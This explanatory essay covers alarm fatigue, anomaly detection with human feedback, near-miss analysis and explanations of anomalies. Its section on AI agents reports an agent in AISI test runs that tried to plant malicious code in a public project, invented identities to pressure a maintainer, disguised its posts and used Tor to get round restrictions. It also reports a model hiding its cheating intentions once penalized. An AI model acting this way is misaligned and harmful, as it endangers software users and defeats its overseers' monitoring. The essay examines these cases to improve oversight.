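People respond less to alarms that are usually false, an effect researchers call alarm fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. They checked 12,671 of the alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. In a 2015 study of videos from a children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses responded more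 slowly if many alarms in the previous two hours had required no action. A busy shift could cause both the alarms and the delays, so the study doesn't prove that the alarms slowed the nurses.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. In the 1990s James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true. An operator who did the same with the alerts in the example would answer one in 100, so the team would catch about one of the 100 bad events instead of 99. Real operators might behave differently when lives are at stake, but Knight Capital's staff also paid little attention to the 97 emails that could have warned them.

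Feedback usually reduces the number of useless alerts, but Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2024), in *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, found that it can also increase them. They searched about 67 million light curves for unusual objects, and an expert checked 100 candidates from each run. The table shows how many candidates were artefacts, such as satellite trails and camera faults, which the expert marked as uninteresting.

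| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 11 | 48 | 22 |
| AAD | 27 | 59 | 12 |
| Isolation forest with an artefact score | 10 | 34 | 14 |
| AAD with an artefact score | 3 | 21 | 15 |

In two of the three runs, the expert saw more artefacts with feedback than without it. Artefacts come in many forms, so learning to avoid satellite trails does little to remove camera faults. The researchers then trained a separate program to estimate how likely each object was to be real, and added its score to the data. With the score, the number of artefacts that AAD showed the expert over the three runs fell from 98 to 39. This saved the expert time, but it relied on earlier work by experts, who had labelled the program's 3,311 training objects over about six years.

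A simple rule can sometimes help more than feedback. Asteroids made up a large share of Fink's early alerts, but because an asteroid moves, it usually appears only once in the same place. The team now requires at least four measurements in each colour before the software processes an alert, which has removed most of the asteroids. The rule also delays alerts for real events until the telescope has observed them several times.

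### Teaching the detector to ignore real trouble

An expert may mark a case as normal because she has recognized a harmless cause, or because she can't explain it and nothing bad happened. AAD records both verdicts identically and ranks similar cases lower from then on, so it can gradually stop showing experts a fault that nobody understands. A detector trained on NASA's verdicts about the foam that kept breaking off the Shuttle's fuel tank might well have stopped reporting the foam loss.

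*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a detector that treats every flagged anomaly as a false positive during retraining unless an expert has explicitly confirmed it. If experts have time to check a fifth of the alerts in the earlier example, they confirm about 20 of the 99 real ones, and the other 79 enter the training data as false alarms. The detector then learns from about four wrongly labelled anomalies for every correctly labelled one. The paper calls this default "deliberately pessimistic", and it should keep false alarms down. But the pessimism applies only to the detector's accuracy, because the default treats a vehicle as fine whenever nobody has had time to check the alert.

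A third verdict, "unexplained", would remove much of this danger. The program would leave such cases out of its training data, and they would stay open until someone found the cause. This would take discipline, because a busy team could soon have hundreds of open cases.

The team can also reserve some of its time to review cases in the order they were ranked before any feedback. This could help because, in the supernova catalogue, the plain forest found five true anomalies that AAD left out. Das and colleagues kept one setting in their own method very low for a related reason. The setting pushes confirmed anomalies and normal cases further apart, and a high value discourages exploration.

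Another option is to limit what feedback may change. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) discusses a method by Vishwakarma and colleagues in which verdicts change only the alarm threshold, not the detector's picture of what is normal, with a guarantee on the rate of false positives. For factory inspection, the paper instead proposes that quality engineers correct the stored picture of normality directly, without retraining. An engineer's mistake then takes effect immediately, but if the factory logs every correction, a colleague can find and reverse it.

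### What people notice that the software misses

Experts give verdicts only on the cases AAD ranks highest. If a fault scores low, no expert reviews it, and AAD gets no feedback on the miss. The team therefore needs a way for people to report anomalies they notice themselves and add them to the detector's examples.

Even a few such examples can help. The SNAD overview describes a search in which astronomers gave a detector the light curves of eight known superluminous supernovae and ran it on about 14 million objects. They looked at 120 candidates and found eight more possible superluminous supernovae, two of them previously unreported.

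People also notice things that nobody told them to look for. Jocelyn Bell discovered the first pulsar in 1967 after seeing a signal on her paper charts that matched neither a known source nor ordinary interference. More recently, volunteers sorting pictures of galaxies noticed small green ones that turned out to be forming stars extremely fast. These are remembered successes, so they don't show how often observers miss something.

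Space agencies have a more systematic record. In *Extreme Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues count 362 anomalies on the 11 crewed Apollo missions, about 33 per mission. The International Space Station had 67 high-priority anomalies from 2002 to 2019. Of these, 18 were faults in the station's own systems that needed urgent diagnosis, about one a year. The Apollo figure includes minor problems, so the two counts can't show whether spacecraft have become more reliable.

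When something goes wrong on the station, more than 80 experts in 22 specialities are ready to help the crew from the ground, with over 600 years of combined console experience. They often have data that the crew can't see, and the crew's training encourages them to follow instructions from the ground exactly. On a mission to Mars, a message could take 20 minutes each way, so a crew of about four would have to deal with an urgent fault before the first advice arrived.

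McTigue and colleagues expect AI to help such a crew by monitoring data, recognizing patterns and finding the right documents. They don't believe it can replace the experience of mission control, because people adapt better to problems they haven't seen before. They wrote before AI agents built on language models came into use, so AI can probably do more of this work now than they expected. Their conclusions come from observing response teams and interviewing astronauts and flight controllers, not from testing how many anomalies people and software each miss.

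Their figures show that good anomaly detection has required long experience. The ground experts have spent an average of more than seven years at a console, far longer than an AI model usually stays in service.

### The AI's own behaviour

The same methods apply to monitoring AI agents. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, another OpenAI model reviews each session after it ends. It checks the agent's tool use and internal reasoning for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

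A surprise score compares the agent's behaviour with what agents usually do, whereas this monitor compares it with what the user wanted. This helps if agents often misbehave in the same way, since common misbehaviour is not surprising. But the monitor can misunderstand the user, and two models from the same developer may share blind spots. The base-rate problem also remains. If one session in 10,000 is bad and the monitor has the error rates in the earlier example, reviewers will find about one real case in every hundred they open.

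Long sessions make false alarms more likely. Suppose a monitor checks each step separately and wrongly flags one ordinary step in 1,000. In a session of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

A stricter threshold for each step would reduce the false alarms, but an agent can also go wrong through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Adding up the surprise over the session can help detect such a series. Suppose an agent's ordinary steps each have a probability of about 0.5, given what came before. Twenty of them have a total surprise of about 14. Twenty steps with a probability of 0.2 have a total of about 32, although each contributes only about 1.6. An agent that slowly widens its search from one customer's records to everybody's might show this pattern.

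A review after the session also comes too late to prevent harm, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Checking each step before an agent takes it could prevent some of this harm, but every false alarm would then interrupt the work.

Developers can use the reviewers' verdicts to improve the monitor, which carries the risks of any feedback to a detector. Using them to train the agent is more dangerous, because the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to behave. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. A developer that trains its agents on a monitor's alerts would therefore need a second check, not used in training, to tell whether fewer alerts mean better behavior.

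## Near misses

Near misses are among the events that high-reliability organizations most want to study, but an alarm for unusual behaviour will fail to detect many of them because a near miss can look like normal operations. To recognize one, the team has to compare what happened with what could easily have happened instead.

### Dietterich's counterfactual definition

Dietterich makes this comparison exact with a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each state of the world according to how good it is. Take the state *s* that the system has reached at time *t*. Go back a few steps, change an earlier state or action slightly, and run a causal model forward from there to get the state *s*′ that the system would have reached instead. The event was a near miss if

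*U*(*s*′) ≪ *U*(*s*)

where ≪ means "is far less than".

Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes a company's customer database at 3 p.m. Each hour of data is worth $2,000. An engineer copies the database by hand about every ten days, and she happened to do it at 2 p.m. that day.

1. In the actual history, the company restores the two o'clock copy and loses one hour of data, worth $2,000.
2. Now change one earlier action. The engineer gets a phone call at two and puts off the copy until four.
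3. Run the model forward with the deletion still at three. The latest copy is ten days old.
4. The company loses 240 hours of data, worth $480,000, so the deletion was a near miss.

The model has to be causal because correlations can give the wrong answer in the third step. Careful engineers often copy a database just before risky work, so copies and deletions tend to occur together in the company's logs. A program that had learned only this pattern might predict that without the copy there would have been no deletion. A causal model can remove the copy and keep the deletion, because the copy did not cause it.

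### How small and how likely a change

Dietterich's slides set no limit on the size of the change, though what counts as a near miss depends heavily on that limit. On a two-lane road, a slight turn of the wheel at the wrong moment would put any car into oncoming traffic. If that counts as a small change, almost every drive on such a road is a near miss.

Likelihood is a better guide than size. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, three researchers who study how people react to near misses, require "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster", in a passage that Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. One way to build this into the calculation is to average the loss over all the ways the event could have gone, weighted by their probabilities:

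average loss = Σ P(variation) × (loss in that variation)

If the deletion could have come at any point between two manual copies, the latest copy would be five days old on average, for a loss of $240,000. Compare a second company whose software copies the database every hour and fails one time in 1,000. Its average loss from the same deletion is

0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $240,000 = $1,239

Both companies might lose the same $2,000 on the day, but only the first was lucky.

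An engineer can write a causal model for a database in an afternoon, although she might forget to ask whether the agent's password would also have let it delete copies of the database. An agent's own behaviour is harder to model, but a team can sometimes measure it by restarting the agent from a saved point in a sealed test environment. If the agent deletes the database in 30 out of 100 replays, the team can estimate how often to expect this. The team can learn much less from replays about how customers, colleagues or strangers on the internet would have reacted.

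### Anomalies, routine events and working safeguards

| Event | Unusual? | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|
| A broken thermometer in the lobby reads −40° | Yes | No, since no likely change leads to harm |
| An agent clears out a test database whose name differs by one letter from the live one | No | Yes, if the agent sometimes confuses similar names |
| A permission check stops an agent from deleting the live database | Perhaps | Depends on how often the check fails |

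A surprise score would flag the thermometer and probably ignore the test database, since the agent runs the same clean-up command every night. Some official definitions have a similar gap. Gnoni, Marais and Saleh quote NASA's definition, which describes "an anomaly" that signals the potential for worse consequences, so an organization that took it literally would never investigate the clean-up command.

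Researchers disagree about whether an error caught by a safeguard is a near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) counts only good outcomes that depended on chance, and excludes disasters that somebody averted by a last-minute effort. Hospitals often include any error that a colleague or a safeguard caught in time. Dietterich's definition could support either view, depending on whether removing the safeguard is a small change.

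In most cases, the safeguard's failure rate determines whether an event counts as a near miss. If the permission check fails once in 100,000 attempts and a failure costs $240,000, the average loss per attempt is $2.40. If the only safeguard is a tired reviewer who misses one bad command in four, the average loss is $60,000. The first case is hardly a near miss, but the company should still log it, because the agent tried to delete the live database and the estimated failure rate may be wrong.

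### Why people learn the wrong lesson

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people notice luck when they judge a decision. Students, NASA managers and contractors read about Chris, a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Under time pressure, Chris skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. The story then ended in one of three ways:

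- **Success.** The spacecraft worked without any trouble.
- **Near miss.** The flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be.
- **Failure.** The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in the wrong place, and the spacecraft was lost.

Chris made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated the lucky Chris about the same as the successful one. They considered the lucky Chris more deserving of promotion than the one who lost the spacecraft, according to Dillon and Tinsley's summary in *Management Insights* (2008). In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses saw a situation as less risky and were more likely to choose the dangerous option.

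A harmless outcome can be a good reason to worry less, so this is not obviously a mistake. Whether it is depends on what people count as evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shuttle has a bad fuel tank. Foam from a bad tank hits the shuttle on half of all launches, and foam from a good one on 5%. One hit in ten is fatal. After a launch on which foam hits the shuttle and does no harm, the odds of a bad tank are

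(1/9) × (0.50 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9) = 10/9

which is a probability of 53%. A manager who records only that the shuttle came home safely would calculate

(1/9) × 0.95 / 0.995 = 0.106

and lower the probability to 9.6%. The same flight is a serious warning to the person who counts the hit and mild reassurance to the person who counts the landing.

The kind of foam strike that destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003 had caused near misses on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. In research the article describes, Peter Madsen found that NASA catalogued near misses better in periods when its leaders backed up their talk of safety and stressed the importance of a project. Few people were reporting near misses when Columbia flew.

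Most people take near misses for false alarms until something bad happens, according to AIHA's *interpreting near misses*. Wording can change this. Tinsley and colleagues found that people took more risks when they saw an event as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. So the report "the agent deleted the live database and we had a copy by chance" would probably prompt more precautions than "database restored, no customer impact".

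Many people don't recognize near misses. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a survey of 349 nurses, only 33% correctly identified a near miss, and 42% called it a hazard. About half said they rarely or never reported near misses to the hospital's system. The survey covered only one hospital, but it suggests that asking staff to report near misses without giving examples will produce few useful reports.

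### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Dietterich noted in 2018 that high-reliability organizations try to avoid this by circulating descriptions of near misses widely instead of sending them up a fixed reporting line.

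The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System protects pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in two ways.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System keeps reports confidential and limits punishment for the people who file them. NASA's analysts read each report, contact the person if they need more detail, and remove names and other identifying facts before anyone else sees it. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it waives the penalty as long as the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and they had not broken the rules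 in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

People now file roughly 100,000 reports a year, and the total since 1976 exceeds two million. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one airport may reflect more danger there or only more willingness to report. The waiver also attracts reports from people who think they have broken a rule, so dangers that involve no violation may be underrepresented.

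Near-miss records don't prevent accidents unless someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data and had not acted on the pattern. The count also depends heavily on how an organization defines a near miss, since the stricter definition here includes only about one in 179 of these events.

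### Predicting a collision before it happens

Collision-avoidance software applies the same reasoning to the future. The older system on airliners, TCAS, works mainly from the time left before two aircraft meet. If they are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, or a quarter of a mile per second, that time is

6 / 0.25 = 24 seconds

which is usually short enough for an alert. ACAS X, the newer system that Dietterich gives as his example, uses probabilities. It considers many ways in which both aircraft might move over the next half-minute, and chooses the instruction with the lowest expected cost.

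Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an instruction to climb carries a penalty of 0.01, because unnecessary climbs are disruptive and lead pilots to ignore the system. If the risk of collision is 3% without the climb and 0.2% with it, the expected penalty is 0.03 without the instruction and 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.012 with it, so the software issues the instruction. If the risk is 0.5% without the climb and 0.1% with it, the expected penalty is 0.005 without the instruction and 0.011 with it, so the software doesn't issue one.

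Dietterich considers near-miss detection under-studied. Near misses are easier to detect with aircraft, because aircraft obey known physics and engineers agree on what counts as a disaster. An AI agent on the open internet might write to a stranger, install a program or change a password, and nobody has a good model of what would follow. A team could still use near-miss detection software for a narrow set of dangerous actions whose consequences the team understands, such as deletions and payments.

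### The AISI test runs of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published an unusually full account of an AI near miss. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

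| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the table is poor evidence of how often each model misbehaves. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

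Under Dietterich's test, if the maintainer had said yes instead of no, a public project would have distributed malicious code to its users. Code review worked as a safeguard, but it depended on one person's judgement under deliberate pressure. AISI describes the margin in several of the cases as narrow and notes that it depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. If a maintainer approves such a change one time in 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 similar attempts on different projects will succeed.

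Luck also played a part in the discovery. The agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI's general security monitoring detected the Tor traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring specifically for the evaluation, so an agent that had not needed Tor might have continued for longer.

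AISI's explanation of its own role resembles the pattern Dillon and Tinsley found. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some tasks were also misconfigured, which made it seem that agents could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits, although agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring, and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

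According to a passage of the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real people. The answer matters for explaining the behaviour, but the maintainer's project was in the same danger either way. The case is a borderline near miss, because AISI found no real-world harm but does mention some limited effects. In other incidents that summer, agents did break into outside organizations.

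### Whether the new reporting rules cover near misses

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have introduced requirements to report AI incidents, and most apply only once someone has been harmed.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Covers harmless events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days for high-risk systems, less for the gravest cases | No |
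| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only the deception |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Only the deception |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It lists near misses among the reasons for a developer to reassess its safety framework, but its reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents.

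California's exception covers only cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent in AISI's tests deceived a software maintainer, so its behaviour would probably not qualify. These laws also apply to companies that develop or supply AI, and AISI published its account voluntarily.

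New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2025. It covered events such as a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer might have had to report a case like AISI's under that wording, but the amended law replaced it with a definition close to California's.

### The case against wide reporting

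The most practical objection is that there would be too many near misses to examine. If only one task in 1,000 qualified, a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day would have 1,000 cases daily. Usually only a few people know that a near miss has happened, and an organization can't rank near misses by damage because they cause none. Surfing Complexity's *You're missing your near misses* (2025), a blog post on software operations, concludes that choosing which to examine is a matter of judgement. A regulator that received every case could easily overlook the one that mattered, as the FAA did with the helicopters.

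Dietterich's definition is a partial answer. A near miss causes no actual damage, but the average loss over its likely variations is above zero, and a company can rank cases by that figure even if its estimates are rough. It could investigate the top ten each week, plus a few chosen at random in case the estimates are badly wrong. Regulators could then require reports only above some level of potential harm, so that a company would have to report an attempt to plant malicious code in public software but not a blocked deletion in a test environment.

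Liability is harder to deal with. A written report that an agent nearly caused a disaster would help anyone who later sues the company over a similar event, so its lawyers have a reason to discourage such reports. Aviation addressed this by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. This would be harder to do for AI because the FAA's waiver protects individuals who made honest mistakes, and a similar promise to a large company could excuse it from fixing a known danger. A regulator could protect only the report itself and leave the company liable for any harm that followed. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) points out that the struggle over blame after an accident can obscure its causes. There is less to fight over after a near miss because there are no victims.

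A detailed report of how an agent got past a network restriction can also help attackers do the same. Confidential reports reduce this risk, and California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests. But other developers can't learn from confidential reports, which was also the problem with United's warning in 1974. AISI notified GitHub before publishing and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind, so the public account gave attackers less to use.

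## Explaining what went wrong

A report of a near miss is most useful to other teams if it explains what nearly happened and why. But "explanation" can mean several things. A feature explanation lists the readings or details that made a case look unusual. A causal explanation, or diagnosis, identifies what produced them. A self-report is an AI's account of why it gave an answer or took an action. A team can have any one of these without the other two.

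### Why an odd feature is not a cause

Dietterich illustrates the difference with a credit card purchase. A fraud detector flags a payment because it is much larger than what the customer normally spends. The customer has just bought a house and is buying furniture for it. The detector's explanation is accurate, but its data does not include the house purchase.

The size of the payment may not help an investigator choose between possible causes. Suppose a customer is five times as likely to have moved house this month as to have had her card stolen. If new homeowners and thieves are equally likely to spend $6,000 on furniture, the purchase leaves the odds at 5 to 1 in favor of a move. A detail that is more likely under one cause than the other is much more useful. If the furniture is going to an address she gave the bank before the purchase, and this is 20 times as likely after a move as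 after a theft, the odds become 100 to 1. But a detector might not list the address, because it isn't unusual.

A symptom can also look more unusual than its cause. Navarro and Rossi (2021), in *HURRA! Human readable router anomaly detection*, studied faults in internet routers at 28 service providers. In one case, a router was discarding large numbers of data packets because they had passed through too many routers. The expert who solved the case marked the fault as the routing loop that was sending the packets in circles, rather than the discarded packets.

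Navarro and Rossi's software ranks a router's measurements by how much they changed during the fault. It then moves a measurement up if experts have often blamed it, and down if they have often ignored it despite a large change. This saved experts from checking about 50 measurements per case on average. The adjustment works best for familiar faults, because there are no past verdicts for new ones.

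### Revealing the evidence one feature at a time

An analyst who has to examine dozens of features may miss the few that matter. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) proposes showing her the features one at a time, starting with the most telling, until she is confident enough to decide. The paper measures an explanation by how many features she needs to see before she recognizes a real anomaly.

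Their preferred method starts with the feature whose value is least probable by itself. It then adds whichever feature makes the combination least probable, and repeats this step. Take a card payment whose amount has a probability of 0.01, whose hour has a probability of 0.04 and whose country has a probability of 0.05. Ranked separately, the hour comes second. But suppose the customer sometimes makes large payments late at night and almost never makes them abroad:

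P(amount and hour) = 0.005

P(amount and country) = 0.0001

The method therefore shows the country second.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested several ways of ordering features on more than 10,000 benchmarks made from seven public datasets. All beat a random order. On a separate set of network attacks with 41 features per case, the preferred method needed to reveal only about one feature on average. But programs trained on the right answers stood in for human analysts, so the experiment could not show whether people would decide faster or better.

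The test also measured only how quickly an analyst recognizes real anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not help her clear harmless cases. It could make clearing them harder, because it starts with the features that make a case look most abnormal. An analyst looking at the furniture purchase would see the amount first and might block the card before she reached the delivery address.

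### Finding the broken sensor

Software that traces an odd reading to its cause needs a list of possible causes and a model of the readings each would produce. Dietterich and his colleagues built such a system, SENSOR-DX, to find broken sensors in a network of more than 500 automatic weather stations in East and West Africa.

A station might report a combination of temperature and humidity that almost never occurs. This could mean that the thermometer is broken, that the humidity sensor is broken, or that the weather is strange. SENSOR-DX therefore examines the same readings in several overlapping ways, which Dietterich calls views. One view follows a single sensor over time, another compares two sensors at the same moment, and a third compares a station with what its neighbours predict. The software gives each view an anomaly score and then looks for the set of sensor states *S* that best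 explains all the scores *A*(*V*):

best diagnosis = the *S* with the highest P(*S* | *A*(*V*))

Suppose the temperature and humidity pair looks odd, but the temperature series looks normal. To work out what this means, assume that:

- each sensor has a 2% chance of being broken, independently of the other
- the pair looks odd 1% of the time if both sensors work and 90% of the time if either is broken
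- the temperature series looks normal 95% of the time if the thermometer works and 10% of the time if it is broken

The last column shows each combination's initial probability multiplied by the chance of seeing both results, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%.

| Broken sensors | Probability beforehand | Chance of both results | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.04% | 0.95% | 33% |
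| Thermometer only | 1.96% | 9% | 6% |
| Humidity sensor only | 1.96% | 85.5% | 61% |
| Both | 0.04% | 9% | 0.1% |

If the pair is anomalous and the temperature series looks normal, the humidity sensor is probably broken. Dietterich writes in his slides that it "must" be, but with these numbers there is still a one-in-three chance that both sensors work and the weather is unusual. If the humidity series looks odd 90% of the time when its sensor is broken and 5% of the time otherwise, an odd result raises the probability that only the humidity sensor is broken to 96%.

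This calculation treats the scores as independent once the state of the sensors is known. But the views overlap, so one freak temperature reading could affect two scores, and the true probability may be less extreme.

### When the true cause is not on the list

Suppose a farmer has installed a sprinkler beside the station. The air there really is humid, and both sensors work. SENSOR-DX considers only the states of the sensors, and their probabilities have to add up to 100%, so it still reports a 96% chance that only the humidity sensor is broken. The scores also fit that diagnosis very well, so they give no sign that a possible cause is missing.

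Suppose an engineer adds the sprinkler to the list with an initial probability of 1%. She estimates that a sprinkler would make the pair and the humidity series each look odd 90% of the time, and leave the temperature series looking normal 70% of the time. With the same sensor readings, the probability of a broken humidity sensor falls from 96% to 71%, and the probability of the sprinkler rises to 27%.

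She could also replace the humidity sensor. If the new sensor's readings look odd too, the sprinkler's probability rises to 83%. If the sprinkler weren't on its list, the software would still give a 96% chance that the old sensor had been broken, and would have to treat the new readings as a coincidence or a second breakdown. So when a repair that should have worked doesn't, that is a good reason to look for causes nobody has listed.

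Dietterich considers the open-ended list of possible causes the main difficulty in explaining anomalies. The cause may be an outside person or system that nobody knew about, a missing sensor, or a change in the equipment, such as a broken pipe. Even when a team thinks of the right cause, it may have no model of what that cause would do. He sees promise in diagnostic software that chooses its own tests.

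Dietterich gave explanation a D before language models were widely used. A current model could probably suggest both the house and the sprinkler within seconds, which would help with the length of the list. Someone would still have to estimate how likely each suggestion was and find a way to test it.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

In many early experiments, people who received an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people working alone. This seemed to show that explanations helped, but in most of these experiments the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. Participants could have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

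In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation, such as colour highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI.

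On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence figure, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its choice. That difference was not statistically significant, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. Human-written explanations did no better than automatic ones on the reviews.

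Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews, they improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on that task obvious and may have learned to rely on it less.

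A small average effect can therefore hide a dangerous one. Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time, and explanations raise people's acceptance of its right answers by 2 points and its wrong answers by 10. The change in overall accuracy is

0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = +0.08 points

which is almost nothing. But if wrongly accepting an answer costs five times as much as wrongly rejecting one, the explanations do considerable harm.

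*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the two together beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. So an explanation is probably most useful to an operator who could have done the work herself.

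Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* used AI agents to find and read the 420 papers it included. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002).

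This result is exploratory, the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers' checks on the agents' work were small. But the result need not contradict the earlier experiments. If explanations make people accept more of an AI's advice, and the AI is better at the task, people will do better than they would alone even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

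### Explanations from language models

Language models write fluent explanations by default, whether or not their answers are right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers. They varied whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people agreed with the answer.

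| What came with the answer | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong answers were so persuasive partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. People did this well with sources even though they clicked a link only about a quarter of the time.

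People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and a better writer, whether a person or an AI, would leave fewer such clues.

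Errors in reasoning can also go unnoticed because the conclusion seems right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's verdict trusted it more and caught fewer of the errors in its reasoning. This is a correlation, so missing the errors may have led people to agree, or the other way round.

The most worrying result for operators concerns facts that the AI doesn't have. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI knew each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also received a personality rating for each candidate, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Each participant decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

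| In the second 20 rounds | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
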